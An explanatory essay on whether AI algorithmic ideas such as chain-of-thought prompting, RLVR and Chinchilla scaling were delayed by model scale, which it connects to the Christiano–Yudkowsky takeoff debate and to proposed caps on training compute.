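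Some modern ideas didn't help much in a network as small as the 1989 design. A miniature Transformer for images, with about the same number of parameters and operations, couldn't match that design. Karpathy also tried weight normalisation without much success, and he expected layer normalisation and residual connections (shortcuts that carry information past a layer) to matter only in much larger networks.

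More data also helped, but less than the ideas did. When he trained the 1989 network on 50,000 images, about seven times as many, it misread 54. Adding the modern ideas cut that to 24. The ideas therefore removed more than half of the errors with either dataset, so their benefit hardly depended on the amount of data. After that, he found little more to gain without a larger network, which would have been hard to train on 1989 hardware.

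### Tiny recursive networks

A more recent case comes from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that test abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, beating most language models of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.9% on ARC-AGI-2. The model also beat DeepSeek-R1, which has nearly 100,000 times as many parameters. *Less is More* won first place among the papers in the competition described in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

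The network has only two layers, which it applies repeatedly. It keeps the question, its current answer and a block of working notes. In each cycle, it updates the notes six times and then uses them to revise the answer. Three cycles make one round, and it can take up to 16 rounds. During training, the answer after each round counts towards the loss, so the network learns to improve whatever answer it has. This resembles a chain of thought, except that the notes are lists of numbers instead of words.

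After training on only 1,000 examples, the two-layer version solved 87.4% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, while a four-layer version with twice the parameters solved 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau used fewer repetitions for the four-layer version to keep the total depth similar. With so few examples, the extra parameters probably made memorisation easier. Reusing a small network adds depth without adding parameters.

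According to a later analysis, part of the ARC-AGI result comes from voting over many attempts. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested a released version of the network on 400 public puzzles in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*. The standard procedure shows the network 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, with the colours swapped or the grids rotated, reflected or moved, and takes a vote over its answers. The network solved 40.0% of the puzzles with the vote and 29.25% with a single attempt at each original puzzle.

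Repetition at the time of use added little. The network solved 38.25% after its first recursive step and 40.5% after the later ones. An analysis by the ARC Prize organisers had found something similar for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, the 27-million-parameter design that the tiny network simplified. Training over several rounds of revision had doubled that model's accuracy from 19% to 39%, while its recursion gave it only about three points more than an ordinary network. Repetition may still matter in training, because it teaches the network to produce a good answer early.

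The network also receives a label identifying each puzzle. When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the correct label with a blank or random one, accuracy fell to zero. They suggest that the label may select a small program the network has stored for that puzzle, although they didn't look inside the network to check. The test puzzles had different labels from the training puzzles, so the network was not simply recalling answers. But it is unclear how it would handle a new puzzle without a label. A large language model needs no such preparation, so in this respect the tiny network is more like the 40-million-parameter scratchpad model that could only add.

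Newer versions have improved the scores, partly by using more compute. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2 after 100,000 passes through the training data, so models with few parameters can still have long training runs. It also cites a competing model, URM, that reached 53.8% and 16.0% with twice as many layer blocks and twice as many passes.

Large models later overtook the tiny network. In July 2026, nine months after the network appeared, the ARC Prize Foundation verified that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

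## How long each idea waited

Step-by-step prompting waited about a month to be noticed and a year and a half to be measured. Other ideas waited longer. The wait for reinforcement learning depends mostly on which version of the idea we count.

### From GPT-3 to chain of thought

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and in June opened its API, the service that gives outsiders access to the model, to selected testers. Zappable's *GPT-3* (2020), a blog post from 23 July, notes that the API was still in closed beta but that people could try a version of the model through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game whose "Dragon" setting ran on GPT-3. The same month, a reader's letter in Marginal Revolution's *GPT-3, etc* (2020) described players who ignored the game and used custom prompts to have the model write code, translate and tutor them in pharmacology.

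Some of these users found that GPT-3 failed most simple multiplication problems when it had to answer at once, but that they could get it to solve them by setting up a dialogue in which a fictional character worked through the steps. The writer Gwern Branwen dates the discovery to July 2020 in *NN Inner Monologue* and recalls that GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed it widely. He wrote that page later, but posts from 2020 support his account.

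In *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, Robertson (2020) used AI Dungeon to get GPT-3 to add a list of numbers recursively, removing one number at a time. He asked the model how to break up the task and prompted it again when it explained a step badly. He then ran two sessions side by side, one to pick out the next number and one to keep the running total. The model managed small sums but struggled with large ones. Robertson nearly gave up several times while looking for prompts that worked. A reader who tried a similar opening got a muddled reply.

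One commenter expected people to be most impressed by demonstrations in which the human quietly did much of the work, though he saw only a little of that here. This is a fair reason to doubt that the discovery dates to July 2020, because Robertson steered the model as it went along, whereas Wei and colleagues later gave it only eight fixed examples.

In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (February 2021), Reynolds and McDonell removed the human's role by proposing to follow a problem with "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." They credited Robertson and a Twitter user called KaryoKleptid with the earlier demonstrations, and they already explained the effect by how little computation goes into a single token.

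But they didn't measure whether this helped. The only task they scored was French-to-English translation. In their mathematical example, where f(x) = x², GPT-3 calculated f(f(3)) as 27 instead of 81.

The measurements appeared in the chain-of-thought paper in January 2022, 19 months after the first testers got access. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Huang and Chang, 2022) describes how Kojima and colleagues then dropped the worked examples and added "Let's think step by step" instead. Reynolds and McDonell had published very similar wording the year before.

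A commenter on *Impact of "Let's think step by step" is all you need* tried the phrase on GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters, and it didn't help. GPT-J failed every time on a word problem about a car journey. It also failed on the simpler example in the post, where it made up three numbers and added them together. One person's trial is weak evidence, but it fits the threshold in the 2022 results.

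### Rewarding correct answers before o1

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues tried the core of RLVR in *STaR* in March 2022, two months after the chain-of-thought paper. They showed GPT-J a few worked examples and had it write reasoning and an answer for thousands of problems. They kept the solutions with right answers, fine-tuned the original model on them, and had the improved model write the next batch. When the model got a problem wrong, they gave it the answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on that reasoning as if there had been no hint.

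Zelikman and colleagues point out that the basic loop approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model responds to problem x with reasoning r and answer ŷ, and the correct answer is y. That solution then contributes

1(ŷ = y) × ∇ log p(ŷ, r | x)

to the update. The first factor is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, and the second is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the solution more likely. A wrong solution contributes nothing. GRPO, by contrast, also makes wrong solutions less likely whenever the group contains a right one.

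The table compares STaR with two other ways of using GPT-J. CommonsenseQA is a set of everyday questions with five options each.

| Task | Prompted with worked examples (%) | Trained on answers alone (%) | STaR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers of up to five digits | Under 1 for two digits or more | 76.3 | 89.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 36.6 | 60.0 | 72.5 |
| GSM8K | 3.1 | 5.8 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR brought GPT-J almost level with a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times its size, which scored 73.0%. But guessing gets a fifth of those questions right, so STaR also rewards a lot of bad reasoning there. GSM8K is a better test, and the gain on it was small. Prompting GPT-J with worked examples had made no difference on GSM8K (it scored 3.0% when the examples showed no reasoning), so self-training helped at a scale where prompting did not. But OpenAI had already reached 20.6% with another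 6-billion-parameter model by training it on human-written solutions, which in 2022 was a better way to get a small model to do mathematics.

Zelikman and colleagues found that STaR couldn't improve GPT-2 even on arithmetic, and concluded that a model has to do better than chance before STaR can improve it. GPT-J was borderline on GSM8K. At a success rate of 3.1%, 16 attempts per problem would produce at least one right answer on about 40% of problems if all were equally hard. But many of those answers might be lucky. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more varied solutions to get more right answers, the trained models got worse, because more of the right answers came from faulty reasoning.

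A stronger model removed much of this difficulty. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran a similar loop that November on a 70-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla work. The model wrote 96 solutions to each of about 7,100 GSM8K training problems, and the researchers fine-tuned it on every solution that ended in the right number. They ran five rounds, which would come to about 3.4 million solutions, nearly two-thirds of the 5.3 million that R1-Zero wrote. The only human-written steps used in the training were five worked examples in the prompt.

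With a majority vote over 96 solutions, the model's score rose from 58.5% to 76.5%. Training on the human-written solutions gave 77.7%. At 70 billion parameters, training on a model's own correct solutions therefore worked almost as well as training on human ones, whereas at 6 billion it had worked much less well. The two teams used different models and scoring methods, so the comparison is loose, but the change is large.

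By the end of 2022, a published experiment had shown a large gain from checking only final answers. It also gave people a reason to try other methods, because 19.8% of the model's correct answers contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4% after training on human solutions. Uesato and colleagues got their lowest error on final answers by combining human solutions with a reward model, a second network trained to judge solutions. That system answered 87.3% of problems correctly, and 3.4% of its correct answers contained a faulty step. DeepSeek later trained R1-Zero without such a network.

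Researchers kept extending STaR. *RL-STaR* (2024) lists several successors, including V-STaR, which also learns from wrong solutions by training a verifier to tell them from right ones. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), V-STaR improved accuracy by 4% to 17% on mathematics and programming tasks with Meta's LLaMA 2 models, released in 2023.

Six months before o1, the published evidence still looked modest. Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) compared several algorithms in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* and found that they did about equally well. Expert iteration, the family of methods that includes STaR, did best in most cases and stopped improving after at most about a million samples. Havrilla and colleagues concluded that the models explored little beyond the solutions they could already write after fine-tuning. Yue and colleagues later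 reached a similar conclusion about RLVR.

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without publishing its recipe, so the best evidence of what had changed comes from DeepSeek's R1-Zero. DeepSeek kept updating the same model, whereas Zelikman and colleagues restarted from the original model after every round. Uesato and colleagues also restarted each round in their version without human solutions. R1-Zero also trained on harder problems, and its solutions grew to thousands of tokens. It is unclear which of these differences mattered most.

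The most direct test of the lag would be to run R1-Zero's recipe on a model from 2020 to 2023, which none of these experiments did. V-STaR used models from that period but a different method, and DeepSeek's successful runs used models from 2024. GPT-3 would have had trouble because its limit of 2,048 tokens, including the question, was too short for R1-Zero's longer solutions. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had room for several thousand tokens and is a plausible first candidate, but only OpenAI could have trained it further.

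### The lags compared

The table separates RLVR into the simple loop, which improved short solutions, and the version that produces long reasoning. It includes rotary encoding of token order as an example of an idea that already works on small models.

| Idea | Dependence on scale | First model on which it would have worked | Discovery | Lag | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Threshold | GPT-3, opened to testers in June 2020 | July 2020 by users; January 2022 as a measured method | 1 month; 19 months | High |
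| Instruction tuning | Growing gain | T5, October 2019 | May 2020 in an early form; September 2021 as FLAN | 7 months; 23 months | Fairly high |
| RLVR, short solutions | Threshold in success rate | GPT-J, mid-2021; probably GPT-3, May 2020 | March 2022 | 9 months; 22 months | Fairly high for GPT-J |
| RLVR, long reasoning | Threshold in success rate | Unknown; perhaps GPT-4, March 2023 | September 2024, when o1 came out | Perhaps 18 months | Low |
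| Transformer | Growing gain | None needed; its main parts existed by mid-2016 | June 2017 | Under a year from the last part | Low |
| Chinchilla scaling | Hidden gain | GPT-3, May 2020 | March 2022 | 22 months | High for the dates, moderate for the gain |
| Rotary encoding | Works on small models | Original Transformer, June 2017 | 2021 | About 4 years | Fairly high |

Instruction tuning is the idea that has come closest to being properly tested on an old model. T0 and Flan-T5 applied it to T5, which Google had released in October 2019, and got large gains. Both used a version of T5 that had been trained a little further to predict the next token, so the test isn't perfect, but that training took little compute compared with the original. The early form in the table is UnifiedQA, which didn't yet phrase its tasks as instructions.

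Chinchilla scaling is the clearest case of a delay that wasted compute. Kaplan and colleagues published the original scaling rule in January 2020. For nearly two years, from GPT-3 until Hoffmann and colleagues published the correction, developers of the largest models probably used about two to four times as much training compute as they needed. Careful measurements on small models could have revealed the error at any time in that period.

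The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, but this can't explain why the Transformer didn't appear until 2017. By the fitted curves, it was already clearly better at 1.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Graphics chips on sale around 2010 could do 10¹² operations a second, so one chip would finish a run of that size in about 20 minutes at full speed, or three and a half hours at a tenth of that speed.

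Lack of compute therefore did not delay the Transformer, although lack of other ideas may have. Researchers added attention to translation models in 2014, then introduced residual connections in 2015 and layer normalisation in 2016. The Transformer came 11 months after layer normalisation, nearly three years after attention, and about seven years after the hardware. The table gives the shortest figure, but a longer one could also be justified, since somebody could have invented the missing parts sooner.

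Rotary encoding has the longest lag of the ideas in the table and one of the most certain start dates. Gundlach and colleagues measured its gain in a model that was far smaller than the original Transformer but had other modern components, so the gain in 2017 might have been somewhat different.

### What moves the dates

The start date for chain of thought depends on the task. PaLM 8B gained from worked examples on the easier MultiArith problems, and it took about as much compute to train as the 11-billion-parameter T5. If T5 would have gained too, the lag grows from one month to nine. That gain is doubtful, because T5 had learned mainly to fill in gaps in text and may not have followed a prompt of examples.

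Writing out the reasoning is an older idea if we count training as well as prompting. Huang and Chang describe how Rajani and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's original GPT to write explanations in 2019, and found that this improved its answers to commonsense questions. GPT was then about a year old, so the lag was short in this form too, but the method needed thousands of explanations written by people.

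Access to large models affected prompting and training very differently. AI Dungeon was a poor substitute for the API. Branwen explains in *GPT-3* that the game answered the first custom prompt with GPT-2 to keep people from using it as a back door to the API, gave players less control over sampling settings, and ran on a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on adventure stories. Players still found step-by-step prompting within weeks, because they only had to type prompts.

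Nobody outside OpenAI could have tried STaR on GPT-3 that summer, because the API didn't yet allow fine-tuning. About a year later, GPT-J gave outside researchers a model they could train, but it had a thirtieth of GPT-3's parameters. Even with this smaller model, Zelikman and colleagues lacked the compute to search thoroughly for better settings and left that to future work. The lag for the simple form of RLVR is therefore nine months for outside researchers, counted from GPT-J, and 22 months for OpenAI, counted from GPT-3.

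Unpublished work makes it uncertain when a lag started and ended. OpenAI's staff had GPT-3 before its announcement, so they may have had longer to notice step-by-step reasoning than the table shows, or may have noticed it first without publishing it. They must also have had the method behind o1 for some time before releasing the model, which would shorten the 18-month lag.

For Chinchilla scaling, the released models give some evidence of what companies knew. Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG, published in late 2021, and Google's PaLM, published in April 2022, had fewer than two tokens of training text per parameter. Companies that knew the better rule would be unlikely to have trained such large models on so little text if they wanted the lowest loss for the money. So the lag for Chinchilla scaling probably reflects when most large developers learned of it. The models that OpenAI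 released before o1 give no similar evidence of when it first got long reasoning to work.

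## Normal sequencing or market failure

Whether a wait of 19 or 22 months is short depends on how quickly a well-funded industry should find easy gains. Forecasters were debating how quickly that should happen before chain-of-thought prompting was named, because they wanted to know whether advanced AI would arrive gradually or all at once.

### The efficient-market argument

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that transformative AI would probably arrive gradually. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so somebody will build it first. If an extremely capable AI could transform the world, a slightly less capable one could do nearly as much, and people would already be living with its effects when the more capable one arrived.

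Christiano defended this view in 2021 in a long written debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that advanced AI could arrive suddenly and kill everyone. Christiano argued that big jumps are rare when many people work on a problem and make steady progress, because somebody has already found the easy improvements. Since many people work on problems that are worth a lot of money, he concluded that progress should get smoother as the stakes rise, and he expected this to happen in machine learning as the field grew. He also thought that small ideas rarely have a big impact without a lot of further work.

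The history of technology gives this some support. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) concludes that sudden jumps in a measure that is already improving seem quite rare. It excludes a measure's first rise above zero, since that has to happen once for everything.

Yudkowsky replied that investment is seldom dense enough to cover every promising path. A field may attract a lot of money that funds work close to the step that matters but misses the step itself. He pointed out that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with most of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

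The two of them soon had another example in EfficientZero, which in late 2021 learned to play Atari games from about two hours of play. It built on DeepMind's MuZero, which learns to predict how a game will respond and then searches through possible moves. EfficientZero also learned to predict its own internal description of the next screen, which gave it much more to learn from than the score alone. Gwern Branwen guessed that MuZero would have needed about four times as much play to do as well. Another participant called the change obvious, recalled people discussing it around 2018, and wondered why DeepMind hadn't tried it.

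Christiano was not very surprised, because few people were competing on that benchmark, no money depended on it, and a fourfold gain in a year was not far from the earlier trend. He would have been surprised if the same trick had proved crucial for robotics, where larger and better-funded teams were working.

This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the theory hard to test, because anyone can say that a surprising success came from an uncrowded field. Language modelling was a fairly small field in 2021, three or four orders of magnitude smaller than semiconductors by Christiano's estimate. Chain-of-thought prompting looks like a small idea with a big impact, since it more than tripled PaLM's score on word problems using eight worked examples, but it came from a field he didn't yet consider very competitive. OpenAI's o1 is harder for his theory to explain, because the company was spending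 billions of dollars a year on research by 2024 and long reasoning may still have been delayed by 18 months.

### The reply from scale

Scale dependence offers a way to keep the efficient-market view and still explain why cheap ideas turn up late. The argument needs four premises:

1. The idea does little or no visible good on models below some scale.
2. Models above that scale had only recently appeared when people found the idea.
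3. People who could use those models found it soon.
4. The ideas we know about are a fair sample of the cheap ideas that would work.

If all four hold, cheap ideas came late because they needed models that didn't exist earlier, and we have no reason to think the industry is bad at searching for them.

Chain-of-thought prompting satisfies the first premise, at least for hard word problems, because the worked examples lowered the score of every small model tested. Chinchilla scaling also satisfies it, because the old rule for dividing compute wasted almost no compute below about 10²⁰ FLOP. RLVR satisfies it if we replace scale with the base model's success rate. The Transformer, instruction tuning and rotary encoding don't satisfy it, because all three clearly help models that a university could afford to train.

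The timing of the models is easiest to establish for chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-3 was the first model above the threshold in the 2022 comparison, and only weeks after its release, players of a text-adventure game noticed the effect. For the Transformer, the second premise is false, because researchers could have shown its advantage in an afternoon on a graphics chip from around 2010.

Defining what counts as finding an idea soon is harder. One way is to compare the wait for the idea with the time compute growth would take to provide the same gain. If training compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, a twofold gain equals about six months of growth. The table converts three gains this way, using the estimates from earlier sections.

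| Idea | Gain in training compute | Months of compute growth it is worth | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting, on word problems | 9 | 19 | 1 month to notice, 19 to measure |
| Chinchilla scaling | 2 to 4 | 6 to 12 | 22 months |
| Rotary encoding | 1.4 | 3 | About 4 years |

Developers overlooked rotary encoding the longest, but this set them back by the equivalent of only three months of growth. An industry can miss many gains of this size without looking foolish. Missing Chinchilla scaling is more embarrassing, because the idea was worth up to a year of growth and every large developer had a strong reason to look for it.

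### When is a model ready?

The reply becomes circular if we use the date somebody found an idea to decide when models were ready for it. Every lag between readiness and discovery would then be zero by definition. To avoid this, we have to set the threshold for readiness using experiments that don't depend on the date of discovery.

We have such experiments for chain-of-thought prompting. Wei and colleagues tested a dozen models from three families on the same problems, so we can see at what scale the benefit begins, regardless of when anyone first noticed it. The T0 and Flan-T5 papers ran a similar test of instruction tuning on a model from 2019, and the results were evidence against a high scale threshold.

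Long reasoning through RLVR has not been tested this way. It is a guess that GPT-4 was the first model on which it would have worked, so the 18-month wait supports neither side. Forethought explains that a clean test would be difficult because RLVR comes after choices about data, pretraining and intermediate training, any of which could change the result. Also, its main benefit is probably that models get better at tasks unlike those they trained on, and there is no agreed way to measure that. Even a rough test on an open model from 2022 or 2023 would be informative.

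### Ideas that nobody has found

The fourth premise is the weakest. We can measure an idea's lag only after somebody has found the idea, so ideas with long lags are missing from any early list.

Suppose that ten ideas became workable each year from 2020, and that people find five of them after one year and the other five after ten. Every idea found by 2026 would have a lag of one year, although the true average is five and a half. A similar bias must affect the actual cases, because GPT-3 has existed for only about six years, and no idea that needs a model like it can yet have waited much longer than that.

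Focusing on famous ideas makes the selection bias worse, because people remember ideas that brought large gains on the biggest models. When compute is growing fast, those are likely to be ideas that benefit from scale. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers who expected large models looked for ideas suited to such models.

One could answer that if many large gains were still unfound, researchers should occasionally find an old one, and we would see a few big ideas with long lags. The list has no clear example since 2020. That is some evidence against many missed gains, and it will be stronger if it is still true in ten years. For now it mostly rules out a large stock of ideas that are both valuable and moderately easy to find. It can't rule out ideas that are hard to think of but cheap to try.

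Older work is more useful here because the delays have had time to end. Shifting the training images by a pixel did much to improve Karpathy's copy of the 1989 digit reader, and it was a missed gain by any definition. But hardly anybody was spending money on neural networks in 1989, so Christiano could make the same argument about it that he made about EfficientZero.

### Data as the missed gain

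Better training text can lower a threshold, as it did for the Llama model that Rahman and colleagues prepared for RLVR. If the right text would have made an older, smaller model ready, then that text was a gain its developers missed.

How far this applies depends on how hard the text is to produce. Researchers needed strong reasoning models to write thousands of long worked solutions cheaply, so such data also had to wait for larger models. Human experts can write solutions too, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that companies now spend billions of dollars a year on expert data. Expert data is therefore not a cheap idea that was overlooked, though it may be worth the money.

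Choosing better text from the web is probably the best candidate for a large missed gain in the record. Patel and Han found that switching from 2019 text to 2025 text helped small models as much as a 12-fold increase in compute. Their experiment doesn't show whether people could have built the 2025 filters with the tools of 2019, but much of the raw text was already online then.

Developers of the largest models may have lost less by neglecting data filtering than the small experiments suggest. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which reports that filtering helps when compute is scarce but helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all.

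### Who was able to look

An efficient market needs many traders. Slow discovery may only show that very few people were in a position to discover anything.

The cases fit this explanation quite well. Outsiders could prompt GPT-3, and they noticed step-by-step reasoning within weeks. Rewarding correct answers required training the model, which only OpenAI could do, and may have been delayed by 22 months. The difference is in the direction we would expect if access mattered, but two cases can't establish a rule, and prompting is also much quicker to try than training.

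This explains the delay but doesn't make the efficient-market argument work. Christiano reasoned that valuable problems attract many people. If a problem becomes valuable only on models that three or four companies own, spending can rise sharply while the number of independent searchers stays small. Those companies also have other uses for their chips, so a researcher at one of them who wants to try an odd idea on the largest model has to compete with work on the next product for computing time.

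A different complaint is that discoveries don't need scale. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, remarked in November 2025 that researchers had tested major ideas on modest hardware. Barnett's figures support this, since eight modern chips would have been enough to develop about half of the innovations he studied.

This settles the matter for the Transformer, since its inventors used a single machine. But testing an idea applied after pretraining requires a pretrained model as well as the hardware for the experiment. Zelikman and colleagues needed little compute to fine-tune GPT-J, but they could not have run their experiment before somebody trained GPT-J. Sutskever's remark therefore counts strongly against the claim that improvements to pretraining came late because they needed scale, and much less against the same claim about prompting and reinforcement learning.

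### Pools of ideas that open with compute

So far we have treated each idea separately. Forethought describes one way the whole supply of ideas might depend on compute, and compares it with the simpler view that the supply doesn't depend on compute.

On the simpler view, all ideas lie in a single pool. More compute allows more experiments, but a larger experiment is no more likely than a small one to reveal a good idea. An idea that saves a factor of 3 today would save the same factor if found two years later. The historical rate of algorithmic progress then measures how fast people find ideas, whatever happens to compute.

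In Forethought's view, there are many pools of ideas, and each opens when the largest training runs reach a certain scale. Researchers then explore it gradually as more of them get enough compute. An idea that would save a factor of 3 today might save a factor of 100 if people found it later, when models are bigger. The larger advantage would also make the idea easier to notice, even in a rough first version. Forethought suggests that compute can partly substitute for "research taste", the knack of guessing which ideas are worth pursuing.

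Chinchilla scaling partly fits this picture, since its gain grew with compute. But even a large gain is easy to notice only if somebody makes the comparison, and comparisons at large scale take a lot of compute. A budget of 10²⁴ FLOP is enough for a thousand runs at 10²¹ FLOP, where the gain is a factor of 1.5, or ten runs at 10²³ FLOP, where it is nearly 4. Developers of the largest models mostly trained one at a time and had nothing to compare it with. As compute grows, each trial becomes more informative, but there will be fewer trials unless compute budgets for experiments grow as well.

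### Progress at fixed compute

Forecasters care about these pools because they want to know what would happen if compute stopped growing. Some expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software without more chips. Others want governments to limit compute.

Because of the pools, progress at fixed compute could be slower than past trends suggest. Forethought takes its figures from Gundlach and colleagues, whose laboratory, MIT FutureTech, attributes 91% of the efficiency gains at the 2025 frontier to the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling. With compute growing as it did, algorithms became about 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025, doubling in efficiency about every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, they became only 155 times as efficient, doubling about every 13 months.

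Even a 13-month doubling time is optimistic as a forecast, because the Transformer supplies nearly all of the 155-fold gain and people can only switch to it once. On the fitted curves, its gain is about 91-fold for a Transformer trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP, which leaves a factor of 1.7 for everything else over eight years. All of these numbers rely on curves fitted to very small models, so they could be far off.

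But the same picture could also mean faster progress. If each pool is different, we can infer little from the ideas available at 10¹⁸ FLOP about those available at 10²⁷, and even less about those at 10³². An intelligence explosion that began after compute had grown much further might find many ideas that nobody could use today. Forethought leans towards the view that pools are richer at larger scales. It points out that the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can make calculations that no other primate can, and that good organisation yields larger gains with 10,000 people than with 10. These analogies are suggestive at best, and a pool that opens at a larger scale could just as well be nearly empty.

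### What algorithmic progress consists of

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is more concrete and sorts the improvements by kind. It acknowledges that its estimates are rough.

| Kind of progress | Examples | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| Better learning algorithms | Mixture of experts, training settings | The Transformer, plus probably less than 10 from 2018 to early 2026 |
| Handling longer texts | Multi-query attention and its successors | Important, but not estimated |
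| Engineering for particular hardware | FlashAttention, splitting work across chips | Perhaps 20 over a careless first version, or 3 once the easiest gains are gone |
| Better data | Expert solutions, distillation | Important, but no general estimate |
| New kinds of training and use | RLVR, learning from human preferences, tools | Not measurable as efficiency |

A factor of 10 over eight years is about 30% a year, far below the fourfold yearly gain that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in 2025. According to the post, his figure may count some progress twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, then buys more chips, and delays from connecting them reduce this to 40%. If its engineers get it back to 60%, they have made training 1.5 times as efficient, but anyone who had already counted the new chips at 60% would count that gain twice by multiplying by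 1.5.

Gains from hardware engineering are also limited, since nobody can use more than 100% of a chip. The engineering takes constant work because chips and models keep changing, but it can't produce exponential gains for long.

The post gives two reasons why the Chinchilla correction took so long: the old rule did little harm until training runs became huge, and finding the error required many expensive runs. The first reason is consistent with the measured gains. The second is weaker, because Porian and colleagues later recovered the new rule far more cheaply, though with hindsight.

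These estimates fit Forethought's pools, since in both accounts most of the measured gain comes from a few changes whose value grew with compute. But in Forethought's picture, new pools appear as compute grows, whereas the post describes a field that exploits each new approach quickly and then runs short of ways to make it more efficient. The post compares this with the view that thousands of person-years of work would keep uncovering improvements worth orders of magnitude. It says the history of language models favours quick exhaustion, though it doesn't describe the evidence as strong.

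### Quick discovery and sudden jumps

That post, which loosely associates the idea of quick exhaustion with Christiano, argues that an efficient search could make progress abrupt rather than smooth. If somebody invents a different kind of AI that needs neither huge amounts of text nor much compute, researchers will get close to its maximum efficiency very quickly, and its abilities could rise suddenly.

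The same can happen on a smaller scale within language modelling. People may find an idea within weeks of the first model that can use it, and so have missed nothing, yet the idea may still bring a large jump as soon as they apply it. R1-Zero's score on a mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning that took about 4% as many GPU-hours as pretraining its base model. Short lags show that people search well, but they don't indicate how large a gain will be.

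If an idea's gain grows with scale, adopting it later produces a bigger jump. For example, if the gain grows as steeply as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, a 22-month delay roughly doubles it, because training compute grows by a factor of about 13 in that time.

Christiano would answer that a weaker version usually comes first, as it did for long reasoning. STaR rewarded a model for correct answers 30 months before o1, and DeepMind got a large gain from a similar loop later in 2022. Anyone watching the technique could have seen it improve. But STaR solved only 10.7% of a set of school word problems, and few people outside the field had any reason to care. Yudkowsky had predicted this pattern. He accepted that one can always find a precursor with most of the technology, but denied that it must have a similar share of the effect.

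This case supports both of them, because they were measuring different things. The method developed in visible steps, while the ability to solve hard mathematics problems rose quickly near the end. Under AI Impacts' distinction, an average over many tasks may climb steadily while individual abilities go from almost nothing to useful in a few months. The steady average offers little reassurance to people whose job or security depends on one of those abilities.

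### Limits on training compute

A cap on the size of training runs weakens over time if better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. Forethought discusses a proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. It therefore also calls for a ban on research into better algorithms, which it describes as "controversial and normally a bad idea".

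The table shows how much depends on that assumption. The last column gives the compute that today's methods would need to match a run done at the cap ten years from now.

| Assumed progress at fixed compute | Gain over ten years | Equivalent of a 10²⁴ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 59,000 | 6 × 10²⁸ |
| Doubling every 13 months | 600 | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 30% a year | 14 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| A factor of 1.7 every eight years | 2 | 2 × 10²⁴ |

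The cap alone would achieve little within a decade on the first line, but it would hold fairly well on the last two, where a research ban would add much less. Forethought concludes that scale dependence makes the ban less necessary.

The lower estimates are too narrow to rely on alone, because they cover the efficiency of pretraining but not better text or reinforcement learning. For example, the treaty would probably have allowed Qwen2.5-7B, which far outscores PaLM on word problems even though PaLM took over three times the compute. Small models can also learn from larger ones that developers trained before the cap. The post on algorithmic progress credits distillation with most of the recent fall in the compute needed to run a model of a given quality, and estimates put that fall at about threefold a year. A cap would stop developers from training larger teacher models, but it wouldn't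 remove the existing ones.

A lasting cap would also give every developer a reason to look for ideas that help models below 10²⁴ FLOP, so the past rate of discovery at that scale could be a poor guide to what they would find. If governments later lifted the cap, the pools above it might open in quick succession and could produce several jumps close together.

### Limits on research

Other proposals would let compute grow and restrain algorithms instead. Forethought cites *AI 2040*, which would raise the largest training runs from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought doubts this would work, because each increase in compute would open new pools of ideas and make those ideas more obvious, so less skilled people with worse implementations could still find them. It calls the evidence for this moderate and acknowledges that its reasoning rests partly on the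 unproven belief that RLVR and other methods applied after pretraining also depend strongly on scale.

The cases suggest that such limits would stop some ideas and not others. Hobbyists discovered chain-of-thought prompting while playing a game, so no rule for laboratories would have prevented it. Only denying the hobbyists access to the model would have. Hoffmann and colleagues used hundreds of training runs to find Chinchilla scaling, and a regulator could plausibly notice and delay experiments like those.

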